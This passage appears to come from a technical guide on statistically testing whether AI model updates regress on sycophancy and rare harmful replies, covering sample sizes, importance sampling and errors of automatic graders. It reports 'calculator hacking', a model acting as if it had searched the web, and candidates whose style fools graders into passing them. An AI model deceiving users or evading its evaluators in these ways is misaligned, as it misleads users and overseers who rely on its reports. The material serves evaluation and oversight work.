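The results for language models were weaker, though still within the design limits. In 140 tests on 70 pairs of fine-tuned models, the interval did not contain the true difference about 2% of the time, and DISCERN detected about 92% of the larger regressions. The models had at most 1.4 billion parameters and classified the sentiment of film reviews and the topics of news articles.

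DISCERN does not cover open-ended replies that a person or another model has to judge, which rules out most tests of sycophancy and tone. Two chat models rarely produce identical text, so they would disagree on nearly every prompt, and skipping the prompts on which they agree would save little. A developer could instead have a cheap automatic grader judge both replies and send experts only the prompts on which its two verdicts differ. But if the grader missed the same kind of flattery in both models, those prompts would never reach an expert. Experts would therefore also need to check a random sample of the prompts on which the verdicts agree, which would reduce the saving.

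## Testing behaviors that are rare

If a model is sycophantic in 5% of its replies, a developer will have plenty of failures to count. But some of the most harmful behaviors, such as giving a suicidal user dangerous advice, occur in far fewer than one reply in a thousand. A test of a few thousand replies may find one or two cases or none, which is too few to compare two models.

### Why the sample grows so large

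Suppose the current model validates harmful plans in 0.1% of replies, and the developer wants to rule out a rise to 0.15%, a margin of 0.05 percentage points. By the sample-size formula given earlier, the test needs about 84,000 replies from each model to reach 90% power.

Only about 84 of those 84,000 replies will be bad, and they provide nearly all the information. If the margin stays at half the current rate, a developer needs about 84 bad replies from each model however rare the behavior is, which means 8.4 million replies per model at a rate of one in 100,000. At a rate of 0.1%, switching to a relative margin of 1.5 times the current rate raises the requirement from 84,000 to about 137,000 replies per model, because the limit then depends on an estimate of the current rate.

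Giving both models the same prompts may not reduce the number of prompts needed by much. If half of each model's failures occur on prompts where the other also fails, the test needs about 42,000 prompts. But if every prompt has the same 0.1% chance of a bad reply, the two models will almost never fail on the same prompt, and sharing prompts doesn't reduce the number needed.

### No events and the rule of three

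A test that finds no bad replies still sets an upper limit on the rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no bad replies in n independent ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If none of 3,000 replies is bad, the upper limit on the rate of bad replies is about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. With the 2.5% error rate used for release tests, the 3 becomes 3.7 and the limit is about 0.12%.

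If neither model gives a bad reply in 3,000, both rates are probably below about 0.1%, so the difference between them is probably small too. Their ratio could still be almost anything. For example, one model might fail once in 2,000 replies and the other once in 2 million. A test estimates the ratio from how the bad replies divide between the two models, and here there are none. The result could therefore show that the new model is within an absolute margin of 0.2 percentage points, but not that its rate is at most 1.5 times the current one.

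In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, to avoid a security flaw when writing code that compares secret tokens. Two thousand attempts per model typically produced no failures before or after the training, so the researchers could not tell whether it had worked. They needed a few hundred thousand attempts to show that the training had made the flaw rarer.

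### Hard prompts

The simplest remedy is to test on a set of hard prompts, which elicit the behavior more often. If they raise the current model's rate from 0.1% to 5%, ruling out a 50% relative increase takes about 1,600 replies per model instead of 84,000.

The developer then has to assume that a change on the hard prompts reflects a similar change in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the share of replies that fell short on its hard mental health set fell almost 90%, from 73% to 8%, after an October update to GPT-5. OpenAI estimated a 65% reduction for challenging mental health conversations in real traffic. OpenAI had built the hard set from past failures, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), so the set probably exaggerated the gain.

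Hard prompts can also miss a regression. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's hard-prompt results with what happened after three model releases. In 13 cases, the rate of one kind of disallowed content in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the hard prompts predicted the direction of the change in only 7 of them. Three of the six misses concerned extremism. No model failed any hard prompt on that topic, yet the rate of extremist content in real use rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

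### Stratified samples

A developer can oversample risky prompts and still estimate the rate in ordinary traffic. It divides traffic into groups, or strata, tests each one separately, and weights the results by each stratum's share of traffic:

overall rate = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂

variance of the estimate = w₁²p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + w₂²p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂

Here w is a stratum's share of traffic, p is its rate of bad replies, and n is the number of replies tested. Suppose 1% of prompts describe a risky plan, and the current model validates the plan in 8% of its replies to them. It makes the same kind of mistake in 0.02% of its other replies.

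| | Risky prompts | Other prompts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic | 1% | 99% | 100% |
| Rate of bad replies | 8% | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| Replies tested per model | 3,800 | 19,700 | 23,500 |
| Expected bad replies in the test | 304 | 4 | 308 |

This division of the sample is the most efficient for these rates and gives about the same precision as 84,000 replies drawn at random. But 23,500 is a minimum, because the usual approximations work poorly with only four expected failures in a stratum.

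Most of the testing effort goes into prompts that seem safe. If the developer tested only the risky prompts and assumed that nothing changed elsewhere, about 620 replies per model would be enough. But a rise from 0.02% to 0.07% on the other prompts would use up the whole margin, and this test would not detect it. The developer also needs to know each stratum's share of traffic. If risky prompts were 2% of traffic instead of the assumed 1%, the test would count any regression on them at half its true size.

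### Importance sampling

Importance sampling extends the same idea by giving each prompt its own weight. The developer draws prompts from a distribution q that favors likely failures, then corrects for the difference from the real distribution p:

estimated rate = (1/n) × Σ f(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

The function f is 1 if the reply to prompt xᵢ is bad and 0 otherwise. If a prompt is 50 times as common in the test as in real use, a failure on it counts as 1/50 of a failure. The method gives the right answer on average only if q includes every prompt on which the model could fail.

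*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used this method on arithmetic word problems with interchangeable names and numbers. In one set of problems, 82% of a model's errors involved the fraction 2/7. By learning which values caused errors and testing them more often, the researchers matched the precision of random sampling with up to 156 times fewer runs. A developer testing on chat traffic would probably save fewer runs, because chat messages have no list of values to vary and nobody knows the exact probability of a given message.

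The same correction works for replies. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal activity to make it misbehave more often, then weighted each reply by how likely the original model was to write it. For harmful requests, this method matched direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies. It also worked for sycophancy and hallucination, though the researchers used only 20 leading prompts for each. The method requires a reliable grader and access to the model's weights, which its developer has.

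The altered model may fail in different ways from the real one, as Reichherzer and colleagues found on longer coding tasks. In one case, the altered model's sample contained none of the failing programs that the real model wrote, and the importance-sampling estimate was about 77 times too low. An error in that direction would make a dangerous model look safe.

Their own method, ALE, partly avoids this problem. It reverses the effect of safety training until failures are common, measures the failure rate there, and uses the probabilities of the failing replies to extrapolate back to the real model. Of its 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, had extrapolated similarly from a less safe version of a model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling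 for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use the unaltered model and sample more continuations of partial replies that seem likely to end in failure. These methods can distinguish a failure that occurs once in a thousand replies from one that occurs once in a million, but an error of up to a factor of three is too large for a test that must rule out a 50% increase.

### Proxies and extrapolation

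A developer can also measure a proxy that varies even when no reply fails, such as the probability that the model assigns to a particular bad phrase like "What a brilliant idea". The developer can calculate this probability without generating a full reply, and use it to distinguish a prompt that nearly triggered flattery from one that didn't come close. But a candidate that has switched to "This is truly special" will score better on the proxy without being any less sycophantic.

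Another proxy is a graded severity score. Suppose 10% of replies score at least 4 for flattery, 10% of those score at least 7, and 10% of those score 10. The rate of the worst replies is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. The developer can estimate each proportion from a modest sample by generating new prompts similar to those whose replies reached the previous threshold. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* to study excessively long and repetitive replies, with as few as 200 evaluations. Their prompts came from an artificial distribution, so they caution that the results do not estimate rates in real use. The approach also works badly if severe failures occur without milder ones on similar prompts.

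Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolated from the worst prompts in a small test. For each prompt, they estimated the probability p that the model would show the behavior and converted it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ tends to fall linearly as ψ increases. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it, so a test of 1,000 prompts could predict the score of the worst prompt among 100,000.

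Of the misuse forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of 10 of the true risk. Forecasts of how often a prompt would exceed a given probability of eliciting the behavior were typically wrong by a factor of six or seven. Such forecasts are useful for deciding which risks need more testing, but they are much too coarse for a non-inferiority test.

The line can also give a wrong forecast if the pattern in the test doesn't continue among rarer prompts, or if the test leaves out the kinds of prompts that cause the worst failures. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) checked forecasts of the highest risk that a model would start its reply with an offensive word, using real user prompts that had been marked as toxic. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

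### Replaying real traffic

OpenAI's method of having a new model rewrite the final reply in real conversations avoids most of these assumptions, but it needs a very large sample. Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Replaying traffic this way predicted the change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for hard prompts.

The replay was less accurate about the size of the changes. For extremism, it predicted a rise from 0.8 to 1.3 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but the actual rate rose to 4.6. The largest error for GPT-5.4 involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of that gap came from differences between the test setup and the live product. Running both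 models through the same setup should cancel some of this error, but not if the setup prevents the behavior from appearing.

Replay can also reveal faults nobody thought to test for. The researchers calculated that auditing about 700,000 replies could rule out any new type of misbehavior that occurs in about 0.003% of replies or more. A behavior at that rate would appear about 20 times on average, and they assumed that their audit would catch anything that appeared at least 10 times. The evidence for that assumption is thin because it comes from one fairly common behavior that the audit would have caught. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear at all.

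### How common sensitive conversations are

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how often ChatGPT users showed signs of distress or unhealthy attachment.

| Possible signs of | Users in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The user figure for suicide includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. OpenAI warned that all these estimates could change materially as its methods improved.

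These figures are for how often the situations arise, and bad replies are rarer. If a model replied badly to 5% of the messages showing signs of psychosis or mania, the overall rate would be five bad replies per million messages. Testing only on such messages raises the rate to 5%, but the developer would have to search about 16 million messages to collect 1,600 of them.

Williams and colleagues give newer figures for bad replies themselves. Per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, their graders found 110.2 with disallowed sexual content, 63.4 with harassment and 3.7 that broke the rules on self-harm. Ruling out a 50% rise in the self-harm rate would take about 2.3 million replies per model.

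### Screening with an imperfect grader

Nobody can read millions of replies, so an automatic grader has to find the bad ones. Suppose it flags 90% of bad replies (its sensitivity) and leaves 99% of good ones unflagged (its specificity). If 0.1% of replies are bad, 100,000 replies include 100 bad ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad replies | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good replies | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
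| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only about 8% of the replies the grader flags are actually bad. If 5% of all replies were bad, 83% of those flagged by the same grader would be. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

False flags also make regressions harder to detect. If the true rate rises by half, from 0.1% to 0.15%, the number of flags rises by only 4%, from 1,089 to about 1,134. A developer comparing raw flag rates would need about 1.1 million replies per model instead of 84,000. The graders used by Williams and colleagues must have had a specificity far above 99% on real traffic, because a grader that wrongly flagged 1% of good replies would produce about 1,000 false flags per 100,000 replies.

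Two-stage review removes most of the false flags. The grader screens every reply, and people then check each flagged reply without knowing which model wrote it. If the people checking make no mistakes and the grader is equally sensitive to both models' failures, the test needs about 93,000 replies per model, and people would read only about 2,000 flagged replies in total.

Testers also have to read a sample of unflagged replies to estimate how many bad ones the grader missed. The estimated total of bad replies is the number confirmed among the flagged replies, plus the share of bad replies in the unflagged sample multiplied by the total number of unflagged replies.

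The estimate of how many cases the grader missed is very imprecise. If people read 3,000 of the 98,911 unflagged replies and find nothing wrong, the rule of three still allows up to about 99 missed cases, more than the 90 the grader caught. If they find one, it represents about 33 among all the unflagged replies. They can make the estimate more precise by reading more of the replies that the grader almost flagged and weighting the results as in any stratified sample. Human judgment is imperfect too. In OpenAI's reviews of sensitive conversations, clinicians agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. Statistical corrections for such errors, covered in the next section, become less reliable when real cases are this rare.

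### When the sample is out of reach

A developer that cannot collect enough replies can still report how large a regression its test has ruled out. The table shows the 95% upper limit for the ratio of the candidate's rate of bad replies to the current model's, assuming that both models gave the same number of bad replies in separate samples of equal size.

| Bad replies from each model | Upper limit for the ratio |
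|---|---|
| 0 | No limit |
| 5 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 1.5 |

If each model gives 20 bad replies in 20,000, the developer could report that the test rules out a doubling of the rate but not a 50% increase. If the margin was 50%, the candidate does not pass. A developer that reports a rate of 0.0% should also give the number of replies tested. A prior based on earlier updates may narrow the range of plausible increases, but the developer should also report the result from the new data alone.

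The developer can also require the candidate to pass a test on hard prompts before release, provided it claims non-inferiority only on those prompts and not in ordinary use. Or it can release the candidate to a small share of users and keep measuring. If a product produces 100 million replies a week, using the candidate for 1% of them yields a million replies in the first week, more than enough to test a behavior with a rate of 0.1%. Testing self-harm at GPT-5.4's rate would take more than two weeks of the same rollout, and any harm during that time would affect real users.

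## How grader errors make bad updates pass

The sample size calculations so far assume that the grader is always right. Real graders miss some sycophantic replies and flag some acceptable ones. These errors can help a bad candidate pass, and collecting more replies makes this more likely.

### How a 2-point loss becomes 1.5 points

A grader flags some replies correctly and others by mistake. If a model's true rate of sycophantic replies is p, then

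flag rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

which can be rearranged as

flag rate = (1 − specificity) + J × p, where J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

J is called Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags replies at random. If the grader is equally accurate on both models, the term (1 − specificity) is the same for both and cancels when the developer subtracts one flag rate from the other:

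observed difference = J × d

Suppose the grader has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, so J is 0.75. The current model's true rate is 5% and the candidate's is 7%, a loss equal to the 2-point margin. The grader flags 8.75% of the current model's replies and 10.25% of the candidate's, so the loss appears to be 1.5 points. The table shows how often candidates pass if the developer compares flag rates and keeps the margin at 2 points.

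| Replies per model | Candidate 2 points worse passes: perfect grader | Candidate 2 points worse passes: this grader | Equally good candidate passes: perfect grader | Equally good candidate passes: this grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 2.5% | 9% | 90% | 71% |
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 23% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 40,000 | 2.5% | 67% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Grading more replies narrows the confidence interval around 1.5 points, which is the wrong value. With unlimited replies, the test would pass any candidate whose true loss was below 2/0.75, or about 2.7 points. A worse grader loosens the margin further. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automatic grader in a live customer system that caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect that human reviewers found. If a grader caught a fifth of sycophantic replies and never flagged a good one, a nominal 2-point margin would really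 be 10 points.

In a superiority test, by contrast, equal grader errors make a real improvement harder to show but don't make a false claim of improvement more likely. Suppose the candidate cuts sycophancy from 5% to 3%. With 2,500 replies per model, the test has a 95% chance of showing the improvement if the grader is perfect, but only a 50% chance with this grader. If the two models have the same true rate, the chance of a false claim is still only 2.5%, because the grader's errors multiply the true difference by J, and J × 0 is 0.

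Medical statisticians have studied this problem in equivalence trials. In *The effects of outcome misclassification and measurement error*, Kim and Goldberg (2001) found that such errors "do not always favour" a finding of equivalence, though errors that shrink a difference might be expected to. The direction depends on the outcome, the error rates, the true effect and how researchers define equivalence.

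In the first row of the table, for example, bias makes the bad candidate more likely to pass, while the extra noise from false flags makes the equally good candidate less likely to pass. If the grader had the same sensitivity but never flagged a good reply, the equally good candidate would pass about 95% of the time.

### Ratio margins

A relative margin is even more vulnerable to false flags, because they add nearly the same amount to both models' rates and so pull the ratio toward 1. The true ratio is 7%/5%, or 1.4, but the ratio of the flag rates is only 1.17. With a relative margin of 1.4 and 2,500 replies per model, the candidate would pass about 53% of the time, compared with 9% under the absolute margin.

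Missed cases do not have this effect. CTSpedia's *Measurement Bias* notes that a ratio is unbiased when specificity is 100%, even if sensitivity is poor. In Martin's *Example of Misclassification Bias*, a test that detects 70% of cases and makes no false alarms leaves a true risk ratio of 2.0 unchanged, because both groups lose the same share of their cases. A developer using a relative margin should therefore set the grader to flag only clear cases, or have people confirm every flag. The non-inferiority test will then need more replies because fewer events are counted. For rare behaviors, even a specificity of 99% is too low, as the earlier screening example showed.

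### When the candidate's style fools the grader

The grader may not be equally accurate on both models. An update can change how a model flatters people, and a grader that recognizes "What a brilliant idea" may miss praise hidden in a long, balanced-looking analysis. The observed difference then has two extra terms:

observed difference = J × d + (change in sensitivity) × p₂ + (change in false-flag rate) × (1 − p₂)

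Here p₂ is the candidate's true rate, J is the grader's index on the current model, and the changes are from the current model to the candidate.

Suppose the grader catches 80% of the current model's sycophantic replies but only 60% of the candidate's. If the candidate's true rate is 7%, the lower sensitivity reduces its measured rate by 1.4 points. The observed rise is then only 0.1 points, so the candidate passes about 66% of the time with 2,500 replies per model.

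Grader errors can also make a harmless candidate fail. Suppose the two models are equally sycophantic, but the candidate is warmer and the grader mistakes some of that warmth for flattery, so the grader's specificity falls from 95% to 93%. The flag rate then rises by 1.9 points, and the candidate passes only about 3% of the time. The small drop in specificity has this large an effect because it applies to all the replies that are not sycophantic, which are about 95% of the total.

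Automatic graders make different errors on successive versions of a system. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, compared 20 pairs of coding agents on 250 programming problems, using software tests as the reference. Three graders each judged all 20 pairs. In 32 of the 60 comparisons, Li detected an error caused by the grader treating the two versions differently. In eight, the grader's verdicts seemed to show an improvement that the software tests could not establish.

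The graders were also more likely to accept a failed solution when a more capable agent had written it. Li found the same pattern in eight versions of another agent on the same problems. This evidence is correlational and comes from coding, but it is worrying for updates in general because a more capable model may also be better at making its failures look convincing.

### What sways automatic graders

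*Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five language models as graders. Presentation style biased their judgments more than the order of the two replies did, with bias scores of 0.10 to 0.76 for style and at most 0.04 for order. Three favored longer replies, Claude favored shorter ones, and GPT-4o was neutral. An update that makes replies longer could therefore look better or worse depending on which grader the developer uses.

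Graders can also be susceptible to the behavior they are supposed to detect. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measured 12 kinds of bias, including sycophancy, where scores ranged from 8.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 39.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Both models are now old, but Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that stronger graders were still biased, though less so. One of the better graders in their study changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the replies appeared in the opposite order.

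The grader's own prompt can add another bias. Developers often include a few graded examples in it to show the grader how to judge answers. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) found that an unbalanced set of examples could make a grader accept too many answers, but did not make it accept too few. The experiment used only one pair of models. The recommended remedies take little work: balancing the accepted and rejected examples, and averaging results over at least four different sets.

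Asking the same grader several times does little to correct its errors. In one test by Yang and colleagues, using the majority of five votes instead of a single vote raised a small grader's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because the grader tended to repeat its mistakes.

### When the grader itself changes

Replacing the grader between two tests can also make the model's behavior appear to change. If the new grader's specificity is 93% instead of 95%, an equally good candidate appears 1.9 points worse.

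In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured such changes in an audit of essay grading. Twelve language models scored the same 977 Brazilian student essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Each of the five version changes studied shifted the average score by 19 to 133 points. The largest shift was from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, which graded more harshly.

Checking each grader's correlation with human scores, as is usual, would not have revealed how harsh it was. All 12 correlations were between 0.47 and 0.56, but the average scores of the harshest and most lenient graders were 219 points apart. One model also became unavailable partway through the study, so a developer cannot assume that an old grader will remain available.

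A company can detect a change in its grader by having the old and new versions of the grader score the same stored replies. In Sunkavalli's audit, 20 essays were usually enough to detect four of the five shifts, while the smallest took about 100. A yes-or-no sycophancy verdict carries less information than an essay score, so a similar check would need more replies.

After an update, the developer should measure the grader's accuracy again, because using the same grader version for both models, as recommended earlier, does not make it equally accurate on both. As Li points out, regrading stored replies can show only whether the grader has changed, because those replies include none from the candidate.

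### Shrinking the margin or correcting the rates

If the grader is equally accurate on both models and the developer knows J, the developer can multiply the margin by J. In the example, a true rise of 2 points appears as 1.5, so the developer must show that the observed rise is below 1.5 points. This restores the 2.5% false-pass rate. For 90% power, the developer needs about 7,500 replies per model instead of 2,500, because the margin is smaller and false flags add noise.

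Giving both models the same prompts helps less with this grader. With a perfect grader and 4% of prompts discordant, pairing reduced the number of prompts needed from 2,500 to 1,050. With this grader, pairing reduces the number from 7,500 to about 6,000 if the grader's errors on the two replies are independent. In that case, more than two thirds of the discordant pairs would come from prompts on which neither model was sycophantic.

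The Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, adjusts each rate instead:

corrected rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / J

In the example, it turns 8.75% back into 5% and 10.25% back into 7%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that when the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity for both models, the corrected difference is the observed difference divided by J. Dividing by J gives the same decision as multiplying the margin by J, apart from the uncertainty in J.

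The correction formula fails when the grader flags nothing, because it then gives a defect rate of zero or less, whatever the grader's sensitivity. *Catching One in Five* describes one batch in which the grader flagged no replies, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

Correcting for grader error can also make the estimate less accurate if the developer measured the grader's accuracy on a different model. In the example of the warmer but harmless candidate, dividing by 0.75 increases the false rise from 1.9 to 2.5 points. In Li's coding comparisons, reusing the accuracy measured on the older version raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

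Fiedler found an even more extreme case in biology questions, where an answer key showed that Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. One grader's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a correction based only on Qwen's labeled answers widened that gap to 33 points (95% interval 19 to 49). The grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers (J = 0.09) than Qwen's (J = 0.38).

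### The "Noisy but Valid" test

A developer normally has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from replies that people have labeled, and those estimates have their own sampling error. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, built a test that allows for it. Their test asks whether one model's true rate is below a fixed ceiling α, such as 7%. It first converts the ceiling into a flag rate:

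α′ = (1 − specificity) + J × α

It then lowers that figure to allow for uncertainty. Writing Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity, the model passes if its flag rate is below

α′ − z × √( α′(1 − α′)/n + α² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − α)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ )

n is the number of replies the grader judged, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of bad and good replies in the human-labeled set. As before, z is 1.96. The three terms under the square root account for chance variation in the flag rate, the sensitivity estimate and the specificity estimate.

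With the same grader, a model at the 7% ceiling has an expected flag rate of 10.25%. Suppose people label 1,000 replies, 50 of them sycophantic, and the grader judges another 10,000. The passing threshold then falls to about 8.6%. A model with a true rate of 5% has an expected flag rate of 8.75%, so it passes about 44% of the time. If the developer knew the grader's accuracy exactly, the same model would pass more than 99% of the time. Feng and colleagues call this loss of power the "Oracle Gap".

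In this example, the developer would do better to ignore the grader. With only the 1,000 human labels, the model would pass about 73% of the time. The grader helps only if it is accurate enough for the rate being measured, and a specificity of 95% is not enough when that rate is low.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on toxic comments, hate speech and the safety of a chatbot's replies. It kept false passes near the intended 5% and beat human labels alone when the grader was good. Prediction-powered inference, described below, usually did better, but no practical method matched the version in which the grader's accuracy is known exactly. The guarantee is approximate. Its error shrinks as the samples grow, but the researchers warn that it may be less reliable with very few labels or rare failures. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a related method that limits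 the plausible range of the grader's error rates.

### What changes with two models

The same reasoning extends to a comparison of two models. If the grader is equally accurate on both, the candidate passes when the observed rise in the flag rate is below

J × M − 1.96 × √( [f₁(1 − f₁) + f₂(1 − f₂)]/n + M² × [Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀] )

where f₁ and f₂ are the two flag rates. The uncertainty about the grader is now multiplied by M², which is only 0.0004 for a 2-point margin. With 100 sycophantic and 100 acceptable replies in the labeled set, the developer needs about 7,800 graded replies per model instead of 7,500. The single-model test needs a precise estimate of the false-flag rate, but here false flags cancel.

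False flags cancel only if their rate is the same for both models, and checking this takes many human labels. A rate 1 point lower on the candidate hides about 1.2 points of true loss. Ruling out such a drop with 90% power would take about 10,000 human-labeled good replies from each model, four times as many as people would need to label to run the whole test without a grader. A small check that finds no significant difference is weak evidence that the rates are equal. On mathematics questions, Fiedler found no clear difference in J between two models, yet the shared correction put one of them 8.9 points behind when it was 0.3 points ahead.

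The alternative is to have people label replies from both models. Prediction-powered inference uses those labels to estimate each rate directly, and uses the grader only to reduce chance variation:

estimated rate = human rate in the labeled sample + λ × (flag rate in all replies − flag rate in the labeled sample)

If the labeled sample has a higher share of flagged replies than the full set, it probably has a higher share of sycophantic ones too, so the formula lowers the estimate. A version called PPI++ sets the weight λ to the value that gives the most precise estimate, about 0.45 for this grader. If the grader is useless, λ is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels.

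The table compares the methods for a 2-point margin, 90% power and separate samples. The second and third rows assume that the grader has judged a practically unlimited number of other replies.

| Method | Human-labeled replies | Assumes equal accuracy on both models? |
|---|---|---|
| People judge every reply | 2,500 per model | No |
| PPI++ for each model | About 1,700 per model | No |
| Rogan–Gladen with separate accuracy estimates | About 5,000 per model | No |
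| Margin multiplied by a shared J | 200 in total, plus about 7,800 graded replies per model | Yes |

Collecting the 200 labels in the last row can require reading far more than 200 replies. If 5% of replies are sycophantic, people would have to read about 2,000 randomly chosen replies to find 100 sycophantic ones. They could sample more heavily from the replies the grader flagged, but would then have to weight the results to avoid overstating the grader's sensitivity.

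PPI++ is probably the best choice for a release gate, because it doesn't depend on the grader making the same errors on both models. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that PPI++ intervals were much narrower than Rogan–Gladen intervals and contained the true value about as often as intended. In Fiedler's biology example, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points.

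Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction because prediction-powered inference can be biased if the labeled replies have a different true rate from the test replies. This is a concern for a company that reuses an old labeled set, but a developer running a release test can avoid it by labeling a random sample of the test replies.

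PPI++ saves less labeling when both models answer the same prompts. In the example with 4% of prompts discordant, it reduces the number of prompts people must label from 1,050 to about 870. Li found a similarly small benefit in practice, with intervals only 5% narrower when people had labeled 80 tasks.

### How many labels are enough

Published calibration sets are often too small for a 2-point margin. In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labels give an interval up to 10 points wide for a single model's rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 labeled pairs to correct a classifier's verdicts on a much larger set. The classifier was right on 91 of the 94 negative pairs, a specificity of 96.8% with a 95% interval of about 91% to 99%, so its false-flag rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. That range would be adequate for estimating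 the rate of a common behavior, but for a behavior with a 5% rate, it is wider than the rate itself.

Lee and colleagues also found that a corrected grader can be less precise than using the same number of human labels directly. This happened with all seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' replies. A grader was more useful on an easier benchmark, and stronger graders came closer to being worthwhile.

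Before relying on a grader, a developer should label a pilot sample of each model's outputs and calculate how many labels the grader would save. The developer can also run the whole test on a model known to be worse, which may expose a weak grader.

### When people disagree

All these corrections assume that human labels are correct, but people make mistakes too, and the same formula applies to them. If a labeler catches 90% of sycophantic replies and correctly passes 97% of the others, a true 2-point loss is measured as about 1.7 points. Taking the majority vote of three such labelers would bring the measured loss back to about 1.9 points if their errors were independent, but voting won't correct errors that all three share.

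Some disagreements have no clear right answer, so a grader's "error" may be a reasonable judgment that the labeler did not share. On one set of technical questions, Yang and colleagues found that the best automatic grader agreed with the reference labels slightly better than people did (0.62 compared with 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The developer can deal with such disagreements by making the panel's verdict part of the estimand, so that a reply counts as sycophantic if at least two of three trained readers, working separately from the same written definition, say that it is.

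Medical researchers use similar panels for subjective outcomes. *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials* describes choices such as how many assessors to use and whether they see every outcome or only suspected events. If a panel sees only suspected cases of sycophancy, it also needs a random sample of unflagged replies, as in the screening of rare behaviors.

A panel may not need to read every reply. *Added Value of a Blinded Outcome Adjudication Committee* compared one trained assessor with a full committee in a stroke trial. The assessor scored disability higher than the committee for 7.2% of patients and lower for 3.4%, but the errors were similar in both treatment groups and did not change the estimated effect. A developer could use one reader for most replies and a panel for a random subset, with the models' names hidden.

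The subset also helps check the definition. If the readers disagree much more often about the candidate's replies than about the current model's, human accuracy probably differs between the models too. The developer should then clarify the definition and have readers who have not seen the results relabel both models' replies.

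## Checking that the test could have detected a regression

A candidate may pass because it is no worse than the current model, or because the test would have passed it even if it were worse. A passing result doesn't reveal faults in the test, such as a weak grader. To look for them, a developer can run a model it knows to be worse through the same test.

Medical researchers call a trial's ability to detect a difference its assay sensitivity. ICH E10, an FDA-published guideline on control groups, defines it as the ability to tell an effective treatment from one that works less well or not at all. The EMA's 2025 draft extends the definition to any difference that exists between the treatments.

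When a trial finds that one drug is better than another, the result also shows that the trial could detect a difference. A finding of non-inferiority doesn't show this, because two drugs also look alike in a trial that can't detect a difference between them. The EMA notes that poor assay sensitivity raises the risk of falsely finding non-inferiority, but not of falsely finding superiority.

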